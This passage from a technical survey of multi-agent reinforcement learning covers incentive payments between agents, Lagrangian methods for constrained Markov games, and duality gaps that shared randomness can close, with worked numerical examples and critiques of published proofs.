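For these payoffs, the minimum learning rate doubles to 0.01. LIO's own cost term avoids the complication because it uses the rewards given in the first episode, before the recipient's policy has changed.

Full payment is an obstacle even though the payments cancel when two players cooperate and each pays the other 1 point. Each player's incentive function treats the other's payments as fixed, so the player would gain by cutting its own payments if its partner were slow to react. A high learning rate makes the partner react quickly.

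Payments that agents can choose freely after the fact are weaker still. *Gifting* lets an agent give some of its own reward to another agent as an ordinary action. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that gifting adds no new equilibrium in which players choose actions without randomizing to a game played only once. In a repeated game, an agent can make its behaviour depend on whether it receives gifts. In the paper's experiments, gifting made selfish learners more likely to reach the better equilibrium in coordination games, where mutual cooperation is stable even without gifts.

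### Leaving the payments to others

With more than two agents, rewarding cooperation becomes a public good. In Cleanup, every harvester benefits when one of them rewards the cleaner, but each does better if another harvester gives the reward. Dong and colleagues call this a *second-order social dilemma* and found that it made cooperation rise and collapse repeatedly during training. LIO agents learned to cooperate in Cleanup in groups of three but did less well in larger groups.

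In a one-step game with ten agents, contributors pay into a shared pool, defectors benefit from it without paying, and non-participants take a fixed reward instead. Punishers contribute and also pay a cost *k* for fining defectors. A punisher's expected reward is lower than a contributor's by *k* times the expected number of defectors. Agents therefore stop punishing, and defection returns. With *k* = 0.35, the population ended without cooperation whatever its starting point.

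Lowering the coefficient *k* reduces what an agent gains by leaving the fines to others, but punishers remain at a disadvantage for any positive *k*.

Dong and colleagues add a training term that pushes agents that behave alike in the game to give similar incentives, so that a harvester cannot easily stop giving them while the other harvesters continue. With this term, cooperation was stable in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten. Without it, the method did worse than LIO and the other methods they tested in the two larger Cleanup games. The agents may also alternate between cooperating and not cooperating for the simpler reason shown by the spring equations, which require only one agent giving incentives and one receiving them.

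### Paying a partner in order to exploit it

Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself, and the total reward from the environment ended near −3. Two LIO agents avoid this outcome because each gives the other an incentive to cooperate, which an ordinary learner does not do.

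The partner's choice is reasonable given what it receives. An incentive slightly above 1 makes cooperating with a defector worth slightly more than −2, which is what defecting would bring. The next table counts the incentive as exactly 1:

| | Payer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | −2 | −2 |
| Both cooperate, no payments | −1 | −1 |
| Partner cooperates, payer defects, incentive is free | 0 | −2 |
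| Partner cooperates, payer defects, payer loses the incentive | −1 | −2 |

When an agent bears the full cost of the rewards it gives, its gain over mutual defection falls from 2 points to 1. It still does as well as under mutual cooperation, but its partner does no better than under mutual defection.

Adjusting α does not help either. In this game, a partner's cooperation gives the rewarding agent 2 more points whether that agent cooperates or defects, so the bound on α is the same in both cases. An α high enough to stop an agent from rewarding a partner's cooperation while defecting itself also stops two LIO agents from reaching mutual cooperation by rewarding each other.

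An agent that receives incentives can end up worse off than if it had done nothing, even when the pair's total reward is close to the maximum. In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could leave and only the other could pull the lever, a LIO agent and an ordinary learner came close to the best total of 9. The ordinary learner's average reward was below the zero it would have got by staying put. It had received large incentives for pulling the lever early on, and as its exploration declined, it kept pulling even when the incentives no longer covered the penalty. Yang and colleagues note that LIO recipients cannot refuse an incentive, and they leave open how to prevent agents from misusing their incentive functions.

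A promise to pay can do harm even if the payment is never made. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. The best joint outcome has player 1 swerve and player 2 go straight, for payoffs of 1 and 2. Before the game, player 1 makes a binding promise to pay player 2 20 points if that happens. Player 1 would now end up with −19 by swerving when player 2 goes straight, so player 1 will go straight whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore has to swerve, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. Player 1 has gained a point, but the total has fallen from 3 to 2. Because the 20 points are never paid, a cost term on payments made would not have penalized player 1.

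Limiting the size of promises does help. Geffner and colleagues let players increase their promises in small, capped steps for as long as everyone agrees to continue. In one of their games, the only equilibrium gives both players 0, while another outcome gives 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. With a cap of 1 point per step, player 1 promises one more point in each of six rounds, which changes the second outcome's payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the other ends the talks and both return to the outcome worth 0. This threat stays credible because no single step is large enough to undermine it. Geffner and colleagues prove that players starting from almost any equilibrium can use this method to reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off. The proof shows that such a plan is an equilibrium, but learning agents might not find it.

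An agent that gives away reward also needs protection, since its partner may accept the reward and then defect. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has each agent give away a share of its reward and adjust the share to how friendly each partner has been. The agent measures friendliness by comparing the expected return after the partner's actual move with the average over the moves the partner could have made. Zhou and colleagues' agents don't give reward to each other. Each agent instead keeps a running balance of how much a partner has helped or harmed it, and receives an extra reward equal to that balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the partner. This extra reward is positive when the agent helps a helpful partner or harms a harmful one.

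Language models can agree on payments in words. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Each player could propose a contract under which players pay one another for particular actions, and the players voted on which proposal to use. The payer lost exactly what the recipient gained, so there was no coefficient to set. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 without contracts, 0.80 with them, and 0.59 when the game was repeated instead.

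The gains varied between models and games. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with large differences between games. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. When they simulated a population in which users switch to the models with the highest payoffs, the models that occasionally defected lost users and the average payoff rose to almost exactly 1.

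## Setting a limit on cost instead of a price

A designer who knows the acceptable cost, such as two collisions per shift in a warehouse, can set that as the limit and let training find the coefficient.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A *constrained Markov game* is a Markov game with one or more cost functions, each with a limit. When the agents share one reward and face one limit *d*, the aim is to maximise the team's expected return E[G] while keeping its expected cost E[C] at or below *d*. The usual approach replaces this with a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

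L = E[G] − λ · (E[C] − d)

For any fixed λ, the term λ · d is constant, so the team maximises return minus λ times cost, as it would with a fixed coefficient. But training also changes λ, always in the direction that lowers L. If a policy's cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so the policy's worst-case value over λ is minus infinity. If the cost is below the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy with the best worst case therefore solves the original problem.

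A *primal-dual method* alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current λ.
2. Measure the cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose a team of warehouse robots delivers more when it drives faster but also collides more, and the best return it can reach with *c* collisions per shift is 12c − c². At a given λ, the team does best with c = 6 − λ/2. The table shows the first five rounds with a limit of 2 and η = 1, if the team fully adapts to each new λ:

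| Round | λ | Collisions | Return | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 27 | +1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 23.8 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 21.9 | +0.25 |
| Eventually | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The final multiplier is the return the team loses for each unit the limit is lowered. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.9 would reduce the return by 0.81 points, close to 8 × 0.1. A designer can use the multiplier to judge whether the limit is worth the lost return. With a limit of 7, which the robots would never reach, λ would stay at zero.

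The team exceeds its limit in every round before it settles. Since each update adds the current excess to λ, the excesses sum to 8, the final value of λ. A larger step shortens this period but can overshoot. With η = 5, the first update raises λ to 20 and the robots stop moving. The scale of rewards no longer affects where training ends, but it affects how long the team spends over the limit. Multiplying every reward by ten still leads to two collisions, but λ must climb to 80. With η = 1, it then takes 55 updates instead of four to bring the excess down to a quarter of a collision.

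In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026) use the same argument to prove a bound on how far costs exceed their limit. If the step size is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of training episodes, the excess averaged over training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. The proof assumes that the exact expected costs are known, but in real training, cost measurements are noisy.

### Slater's condition

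The theorem also requires λ to stay bounded, which *Slater's condition* ensures. The condition is that at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.

In the warehouse, standing still is such a policy. It earns nothing and causes no collisions, which is 2 below the limit, so its Lagrangian is 2λ. Any policy over the limit has a Lagrangian of at most 36, the highest possible return. Once λ passes 18, standing still is better than any policy that breaks the limit, and λ stops rising. In general, the ceiling on λ is the most return the team could gain over the safe policy, divided by how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. If that margin is small, λ can grow very large.

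If the limit is zero collisions, no policy can go below it, so there is no margin and the ceiling on λ disappears. λ then rises with every collision and never falls.

For a single agent, Slater's condition also helps guarantee that the right multiplier leads to the best allowed policy, but this guarantee can fail for teams whose members act independently.

### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied multipliers to teams with common limits. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the methods that later studies use as standard comparisons. In its setting, agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's cost at any moment depends on its own action and the state of the world, which the other agents also change. For example, a car that runs a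 red light may hit nobody but cause traffic that leads to accidents later.

The first method, MACPO, builds the limits into every policy update. Agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes its teammates have just made. An agent looks for the small change to its policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps its predicted costs within the limits. If no such change exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The changes have to be small because the predictions are based on the old policies and become unreliable as the new policies move further from them.

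MAPPO-Lagrangian instead subtracts λ times the predicted cost from the predicted reward and follows the gradient while adjusting λ. This is simpler and avoids a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters, but the limit takes effect only once λ has grown large enough.

Neither method follows the two-step loop exactly. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) point out in *SafeDiSTL* that MACPO solves for new multipliers at every update. The version of MAPPO-Lagrangian they ran resets λ at the start of each agent's update, so λ has only a few gradient steps to grow.

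Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of MACPO raises the return and respects every limit at every iteration. The practical version has no such guarantee because it relies on samples and approximations. Their experiments also started from unsafe policies, so the limits could not have held from the beginning.

In those experiments, different agents controlled different body parts of a simulated robot, such as the legs of a mechanical "ant", and had to avoid marked danger areas. Over five runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both brought costs to almost zero, while three methods without limits far exceeded the allowed cost. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. On the ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian even earned more than MAPPO, a similar method without limits. A limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so this advantage must come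 from differences in training. HAPPO, another method without limits, earned the highest reward on every task.

### One limit for the team or one for each agent

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) distinguishes limits on each agent's cost from limits on the team's. The choice affects both the return and the multipliers. Suppose one robot earns 12a − a² at a cost of *a*, and another earns 8b − b² at a cost of *b*:

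| | Cost of first robot | Cost of second robot | Multipliers | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team limit of 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 for both | 34 |
| Limit of 2 for each | 2 | 2 | 8 and 4 | 32 |

With separate limits, a unit of allowance is worth 8 points to the first robot and 4 to the second, so the team would gain by moving some allowance from the second to the first. Under a team limit, this happens automatically. Separate limits make sense when it matters which robot incurs the cost, for example when each has its own battery.

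*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, which rises with the collisions that agent experiences, but the team uses the average multiplier when choosing actions. As long as no multiplier reaches its floor or ceiling, averaging the separate updates gives the same result as one update based on the average cost, so in practice the team has a single multiplier.

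The method estimates the future task reward and the future cost of collisions for every pair of agents. The agents use λ to combine the two estimates only when they act, and then exchange messages to settle on a joint action. In the paper's example, one action has an estimated reward of 10 and a collision cost of 5, and another has a reward of 9 and a cost of 1. The safer action becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1/4. Because λ isn't used in learning the estimates, a designer can change it after training.

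In the experiments, three to ten agents had to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. With three agents, a single trained model covered 70–82% of the landmarks at 93–99% safety as λ varied from 0.05 to 1. None of the other methods reached this range, and each needed a separate training run for every trade-off. With ten agents, MAPPO matched the coverage at some settings, though less consistently.

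These tests set λ by hand, so they do not show that a learned multiplier can keep a team within a limit. Training used a limit of zero collisions, so the multipliers could only rise, and Slater's condition, which the convergence proof assumes, could not hold. The collision estimates also assume that the agents will ignore collisions from the next step onwards, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not strictly cover the policy the agents carry out.

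### Agreeing on a multiplier over a network

In a team without a central computer, no single machine measures the total cost and sends λ to the agents. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) instead has each agent keep its own estimate of λ. At every step, each agent averages its estimate with its neighbours' and then adjusts the result according to its own cost.

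The test case shows why the averaging matters. Five firms choose how much to produce and try to maximise their joint profit. Each firm's constraint cost is the market price times a fixed weight, and the average of the five costs must not exceed 0.75. The weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the limit amounts to a cap of 3.75 on the average price. At exactly that price, the third firm's cost is 1.88 and the fifth firm's is zero, so a firm cannot tell from its own cost whether the group is within its limit. Averaging spreads that information. Without it, the second and third firms would keep raising their multipliers while the other three lowered theirs to zero, although the group was exactly at its limit.

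Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates converge to a common value if the network mixes information well enough and the multipliers change more slowly than the policies. In their experiment, a multiplier step was a quarter the size of a policy step after 10,000 rounds. The estimates converged and the excess cost stayed near zero, but they didn't compare the method with any others. Each agent also needs to see the full state and every other agent's actions, so only the costs are private.

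### Dividing a shared cost among agents

A shared cost shows that the team did something wrong but not which agent should change. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, a penalty on all three may make them all back away and stop making progress, when instead one should push sideways while the others carry on.

Zheng and colleagues divide the cost among agents according to their influence on the worst violation. They run the episode in a simulator that can calculate how a small change in any action would have affected that violation. Whenever the violation reaches a new maximum, each agent receives a cost proportional to its influence at that moment, scaled so that the average across agents equals the increase. If the violation grows by 0.6 and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 3:1:1, their costs are 1.08, 0.36 and 0.36.

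These charges affect only the policy updates. The multiplier still depends on the team's total cost, so an error in dividing that cost among the agents cannot make an unsafe team look safe. It can still change the wrong agent's behavior. For example, the method measures how strongly an action affected the violation but not whether the action increased or reduced it, so a robot that pushed hard to avoid the obstacle may receive a large charge.

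The experiments trained each method six times. In the transport task, three robots pushed a package around an obstacle. In the navigation task, four agents passed through narrow gaps while staying in radio contact. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the team reached its goal, never broke the limit, or did both. The even-split row shows the best result among four variants that charged every agent equally:

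| | Transport: goal | Transport: safe | Transport: both | Navigation: goal | Navigation: safe | Navigation: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| Even split | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 90.4 | 12.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

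The even-split variants are the most useful comparison because their agents shared one policy network, as SafeDiSTL's did, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each agent. Teams with an even split often stayed safe but rarely reached the goal, as the three-robot example suggests.

The advantage has limits. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear of them in only 17.4% of episodes and succeeded safely in 3.5%. In a third task, six agents controlled the flow of traffic into a city centre that could hold about 8,800 vehicles before jamming. SafeDiSTL almost never exceeded the limit and completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. One of the even-split variants completed 79% and spent nearly as little time over the limit. The six regions all feed the same centre, so there may be less to gain from distinguishing between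 them.

### Prices that change during an episode

A multiplier stays fixed throughout an episode, so it controls how much cost the agents incur but not when they incur it. A *virtual queue*, from Lyapunov optimisation, a branch of control theory, applies much the same update at every time step. The weight on cost starts each episode at zero, rises when the agents use more than their allowance for that step, and falls when they use less.

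Jeong and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated phone network with three base stations, 20 users and episodes of 10,000 time steps. Each station had enough energy to be on for 60% of the steps, and each user could switch stations in at most 1.5% of them. That makes 23 budgets, each with its own penalty weight.

Queues needed only 10 training episodes, compared with 70 for the multipliers (100 for short episodes). Their weakness is the slow start. Suppose being on is worth 600 to a station that responds only to the current price. With an allowance of 60%, the price rises by 0.4 per step while the station is on and takes 1,500 steps to reach 600. In an episode of 2,000 steps, the station's energy lasts for only 1,200, so it runs out before the price has any effect. A trained policy can learn to hold back earlier, but the experiments still showed the problem. The table gives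 the percentage of time steps in which no station was on, for the version of each method that rewarded steady service:

| | Multipliers | Queue prices | Queue energy prices × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 7.3 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Energy for 50% of steps | 7.3 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| 2,000 steps per episode | 5.4 | 16.4 | 8.3 |

Multiplying the energy price by eight removed much of the gap, but that factor is itself a cost coefficient. Jeong and colleagues had to find it by trial and error, and they recommend values between 4 and 8 only for the conditions they tested.

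In all of these runs, a separate rule blocked any action that would exceed a budget. Without it, every learned method broke at least one budget in at least 96% of runs. With 23 budgets, a policy that broke each one independently in just 13% of runs would still break at least one in 96% of runs. A limit on expected cost allows such failures because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. Where a limit must hold every time, blocking the actions that would break it is safer than penalising them, however heavily, provided the system can recognise those actions in advance.

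### When agents have their own goals

Under a shared limit, unlike in an ordinary game, the actions open to one agent depend on what the others choose, because whatever one agent uses is no longer available to the rest. The usual solution for games with shared limits is a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can improve its result by changing only its own policy while staying within the limits.

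There may be many of these equilibria, and some are poor. Suppose the two robots have a team limit of 4, but each maximizes only its own return. If the second robot uses the whole allowance, the first can do nothing without breaking the limit, and the second cannot raise its own return by using less. This equilibrium has a total return of 16. The split of 3 and 1 is also an equilibrium, with a total of 34. Charging both robots the same multiplier of 6 leads them to this better split, but the limit alone does not.

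The difficulty remains even if both robots are trained to maximize a shared reward. Neither can leave the poor equilibrium by changing only its own behavior, because the second must give up some of its allowance just as the first begins to use it.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, prove that their method reaches a generalized Nash equilibrium in cooperative games where the limits apply at every moment. Agents in these games must plan ahead, because a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be too close to stop. Each agent therefore learns two policies, one for the task and one for staying as safe as possible. The method uses the safety policies to identify the states from which the team can stay safe indefinitely. The agents then take turns improving their task policies, choosing only actions that keep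 the team in those states.

### Limits in social dilemmas

Most of this research tests safety limits in cooperative teams. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) applies constraints to social dilemmas instead. It adds a *mediator*, a program that acts for any agent that signs up. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates if both players sign up and defects otherwise. Signing up is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player signs up too.

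The mediator learns its policy alongside the agents. It maximises the total return of the agents that sign up, but this objective alone can discourage agents from signing up. Suppose three players each have 1 point to keep or put into a pool, which doubles and is then split equally among all three. If all three sign up and contribute, each gets 2. If one stays out and keeps its point, the other two still earn more by contributing, so a mediator that maximises their total would contribute for both. The player that stayed out would then get 2.33, so it would have no reason to join.

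Ivanov and colleagues therefore add constraints that make signing up worthwhile, with multipliers that the mediator learns during training. In the three-player example, an agent gains nothing by staying out if the mediator contributes for the other two at most three-quarters of the time. The constraints' threshold is the amount an agent could earn by staying out. The game determines this amount, so the designer does not have to decide how much selfishness to allow.

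The experiments used one-shot and sequential versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Without the constraints, agents sometimes refused to sign up with the mediator, either because its aims conflicted with their own or because they could exploit agents who had signed up. The constraints addressed both problems. The mediator also had more power when agents had to commit for several steps at a time, because they could not leave as soon as defecting became attractive.

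## Cases where no price gives the best joint behaviour

When agents act independently, there may be no multiplier, or price on cost, that makes the best policy within the limits one of the highest-scoring policies. This can happen even in a game with two agents and two actions.

### Why a single agent has no gap

For any multiplier λ, the highest Lagrangian any policy can reach is an upper bound on the best return within the limit, because the λ term never lowers the score of a policy that respects the limit. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the best return within the limit.

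Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a single agent's gap is zero if its rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof uses *visit frequencies*, the discounted share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, because an agent can match any blend of two policies' frequencies by choosing each action in a state as often as the blend does. Finding the best allowed policy is therefore a linear program, which has no duality gap.

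Suppose a robot's fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, its slow route earns 2 at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 2. Taking each route half the time earns 6 on average and just meets the limit. With a price of λ = 2 per unit of cost, the Lagrangian is 10 − 2(4 − 2) = 6 for the fast route and 2 − 2(0 − 2) = 6 for the slow one. This gives an upper bound of 6 on the return of any policy that meets the limit. The even mix reaches that bound, so there is no duality gap.

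Using a neural network changes little if it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, because the visit frequencies then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Uncertainty about the environment matters more. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a single-agent example in which a duality gap appears when the policy must work across a range of transition probabilities. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

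### What independent agents cannot do

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) studies teams with *product policies*, in which each agent randomises independently of the others, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. This requirement adds quadratic equations to the linear program, and the achievable visit frequencies no longer form a convex set.

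For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Always choosing 0 together is a product policy, and so is always choosing 1 together. An equal mixture of these two policies would have the agents choose 0 together half the time and 1 together the other half, without ever mismatching. Independent agents cannot do this, because if each chooses 0 half the time, they mismatch in half of all rounds.

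This difficulty arises only when there are both limits and several agents. A single agent has nobody to coordinate with, and a team without limits always has a best policy with no randomness, which its members can carry out separately. Chen and colleagues show that the gap is positive exactly when every best joint policy within the limits requires the agents to coordinate their random choices. They know of no algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time.

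### A matching game with a gap of 3/4

Their first example has a single state. Two agents earn 1 point in every round in which they choose the same number. The discount factor is 1/2, so one point per round is worth 2 in total. There are also two safety scores. The first gains a point when both agents choose 0, the second when both choose 1, and each must reach a discounted total of at least 1/8. (A minimum on a score is the same as a limit on a cost with the sign reversed.)

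If the agents choose 0 with probabilities *p* and *q*, the problem is to maximise

return = 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

subject to

2pq ≥ 1/8  and  2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8

For any *p* and *q*, the square roots of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 when p = q. Each safety requirement forces its square root to be at least 1/4. The return is twice the sum of the squares of these roots, so it is highest when they are as unequal as the requirements allow, at 1/4 and 3/4. The best product policies are therefore p = q = 1/4 and p = q = 3/4, with a return of

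2(1/16 + 9/16) = 5/4

The agents mismatch in 3/8 of the rounds, which costs them 3/4 of a point compared with always matching.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the Lagrangian is

2(1 + λ₁)pq + 2(1 + λ₂)(1 − p)(1 − q) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8

The team does best by always matching on the number with the larger multiplier, which gives

2 + 2 · max(λ₁, λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8

This is lowest when both multipliers are zero, where it equals 2. The gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

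No pair of multipliers leads the team to p = q = 1/4, and neither does any fixed cost coefficient. If the multipliers are equal, "always 0" and "always 1" tie, and both score higher than any mixture in between. For the robot with two routes, by contrast, the best mixture tied with the two pure options.

The primal-dual method therefore cannot settle on a policy. Chen and colleagues start both multipliers at zero and use a step size of 0.1. If the agents begin by always choosing 0, the second safety score is zero, so λ₂ rises to 0.0125 and the team switches to always choosing 1. The first score is then zero, λ₁ rises to 0.0125, λ₂ drops back to zero, and the team switches back. This cycle repeats throughout training, and every policy in it has a return of 2 and breaks one requirement.

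Their general theorem for the primal-dual method has the same pattern. As training continues, any shortfall in return shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the weighted violations shrinks only to twice the duality gap. A designer who monitors only the return could therefore miss any remaining violations.

### A shared coin flip

The agents can close the gap by looking at the same coin. If it lands heads they both choose 0, and if it lands tails they both choose 1. The table compares this with other ways of playing:

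| Behaviour | Return | First safety score | Second safety score | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Both always choose 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Independent, 0 with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Independent, 0 with probability 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 | 9/8 | Yes |
| Shared fair coin each round | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Taking turns, starting with 0 | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Yes |

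The coin doesn't have to be fair. Any chance of heads between 1/16 and 15/16 meets both requirements.

Taking turns works without randomness, but the agents need a clock or a memory. Chen and colleagues exclude turn-taking because their policies depend only on the current state, and the game has only one state. If only one round counts, a clock doesn't help, and independent agents would get 5/8 of a point, compared with 1 for agents who share a coin.

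Agents can share randomness without exchanging messages during play. Software agents, for example, could agree on a random seed in advance. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) considers two agents that must always take opposite actions, with each of the two arrangements occurring half the time. Independent agents cannot produce this pattern, but agents that see the same random draw can reproduce it exactly while each acts on its own inputs.

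A shared coin closes the gap, but training may still not find the right policy. When both multipliers are zero, a policy that uses the coin scores 2, but so do always choosing 0 and always choosing 1, so a learner could settle on any of the three.

### Learning without a multiplier

Chen and colleagues also propose a method that uses no multipliers. At each step, it checks the safety requirements in random order. If it finds one that the team fails by more than a set tolerance, the agents adjust their policies to improve the team's score on that requirement. Otherwise, they adjust their policies to improve the return.

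In the matching game, this method approached *p* = *q* = 1/4 from all five starting points tested. With a step size of 0.001, the team met both requirements after about 2,500 iterations, with a return close to 5/4. The proof covers starting points where *p* and *q* are within a factor of 1.5 of each other and their product is between 0.06 and 0.135.

A second example reverses the result. The agents again earn a point for matching, but the only safety score now equals the reward. It must reach 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the agents have to match in at least 90% of rounds. The primal-dual method solves this in one iteration because maximising the return also maximises the safety score.

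The method without a multiplier fails if *p* and *q* initially sum to 1. Suppose the first agent chooses 0 with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. The first agent gains by choosing 0 more often, and the second by choosing it less often. They adjust at the same speed, so *p* and *q* sum to 1 after every step. The safety score is then 4p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1.

This second comparison provides little evidence about multipliers, however, because the analysis assumes that the primal-dual method finds the best joint policy exactly at each multiplier, while the other method has to learn by small steps. In this game the return and the safety score are the same quantity, so a multiplier only rescales the agents' objective. If the primal-dual method also learned by small simultaneous steps, it would get stuck from the same starting points. The failure is also unstable, because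 a slight imbalance between *p* and *q* would grow until the agents matched.

The method without multipliers has its own source of error in larger games, because its guarantee is exact only if the advantage of a joint action is the sum of separate contributions from each agent. In a matching game, the advantage can't be split this way because the value of choosing 0 depends entirely on the other agent's choice.

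### Proofs that conflict with these examples

Khan and Subramanian state in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) that cooperative teams have no duality gap, even when each agent sees only part of the state. They repeat the theorem in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) and base a learning method on it. In both papers, an agent can use its whole history of observations and actions, so agents could take turns in the matching game. But they must still randomise independently, and the one-round version of the game has a gap of 3/8 even though it satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

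The error lies in how the proof averages policies. It relies on a minimax theorem, which needs a form of averaging with two properties. The average of two allowed policies must itself be an allowed policy, and its Lagrangian must be at least as good as the average of theirs. In the matching game, two kinds of averaging are available:

- Averaging each agent's probabilities separately turns "always 0" and "always 1" into two independent fair coins. This is an allowed policy, but its return is 1 instead of 2.
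- Averaging the behaviour of the team as a whole gives one shared coin. The return is 2, but independent agents cannot carry out this policy.

The proof uses the first kind to show that the set of policies is convex and the second kind to show that the Lagrangian has the right shape, but neither kind has both properties. If the team can use shared randomness, the second kind has both, and the proof works.

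In a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian (2025) likewise write that joint randomisation is in general necessary for strong duality, meaning no gap. They also compare two ways of sharing randomness. A team can draw a complete plan at the start, or a coordinator can randomise at every step using only what all the agents know. If the number of possible observations is finite, both methods produce the same range of visit frequencies.

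That equivalence holds on average over many runs. In the matching game, a team that flips its coin only once per run breaks one requirement in every run, even though each score averages 1 across runs. If the team flips the coin every round instead, it can meet both requirements within a run.

A similar disagreement concerns *potential games*. In these games, agents may have different rewards, but whenever one agent changes its policy, a single shared function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's own return. Some models of traffic congestion are potential games, and so is any team with a shared reward. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) proves that these games can have a duality gap when the agents share limits. The best joint policy may not split into independent parts, and a method based on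 multipliers can return an unsafe policy.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, argue that the gap disappears under a stronger form of Slater's condition, which requires that each agent be able to bring the shared cost below the limit whatever the others do. The matching game does not meet this condition, because an agent cannot produce a match on 0 if its partner always chooses 1.

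A small change to the game gives a counterexample that meets the stronger condition. Suppose matching on 0 earns 2 points and costs 1, matching on 1 earns 1 point at no cost, and a mismatch earns and costs nothing. The average cost per round must not exceed 1/2. Either agent can avoid all cost by always choosing 1, so the stronger condition holds. Agents who both follow a shared fair coin earn 1.5 points per round on average, which equals the bound at the best multiplier, λ = 1. Agents who choose independently can earn at most about 1.09, which they reach when each chooses 0 about 71% of the time.

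The proof by Feng and colleagues assumes that the achievable distributions of joint behaviour form a convex set. It follows an earlier proof about correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate their random choices, but here the agents must act independently. The learning method also returns a random one of the policies it produced in training. In the counterexample, a team that always found the best policy for the current multiplier would end up alternating between matching on 0 and matching on 1, so about half of the policies it could return would exceed the limit.

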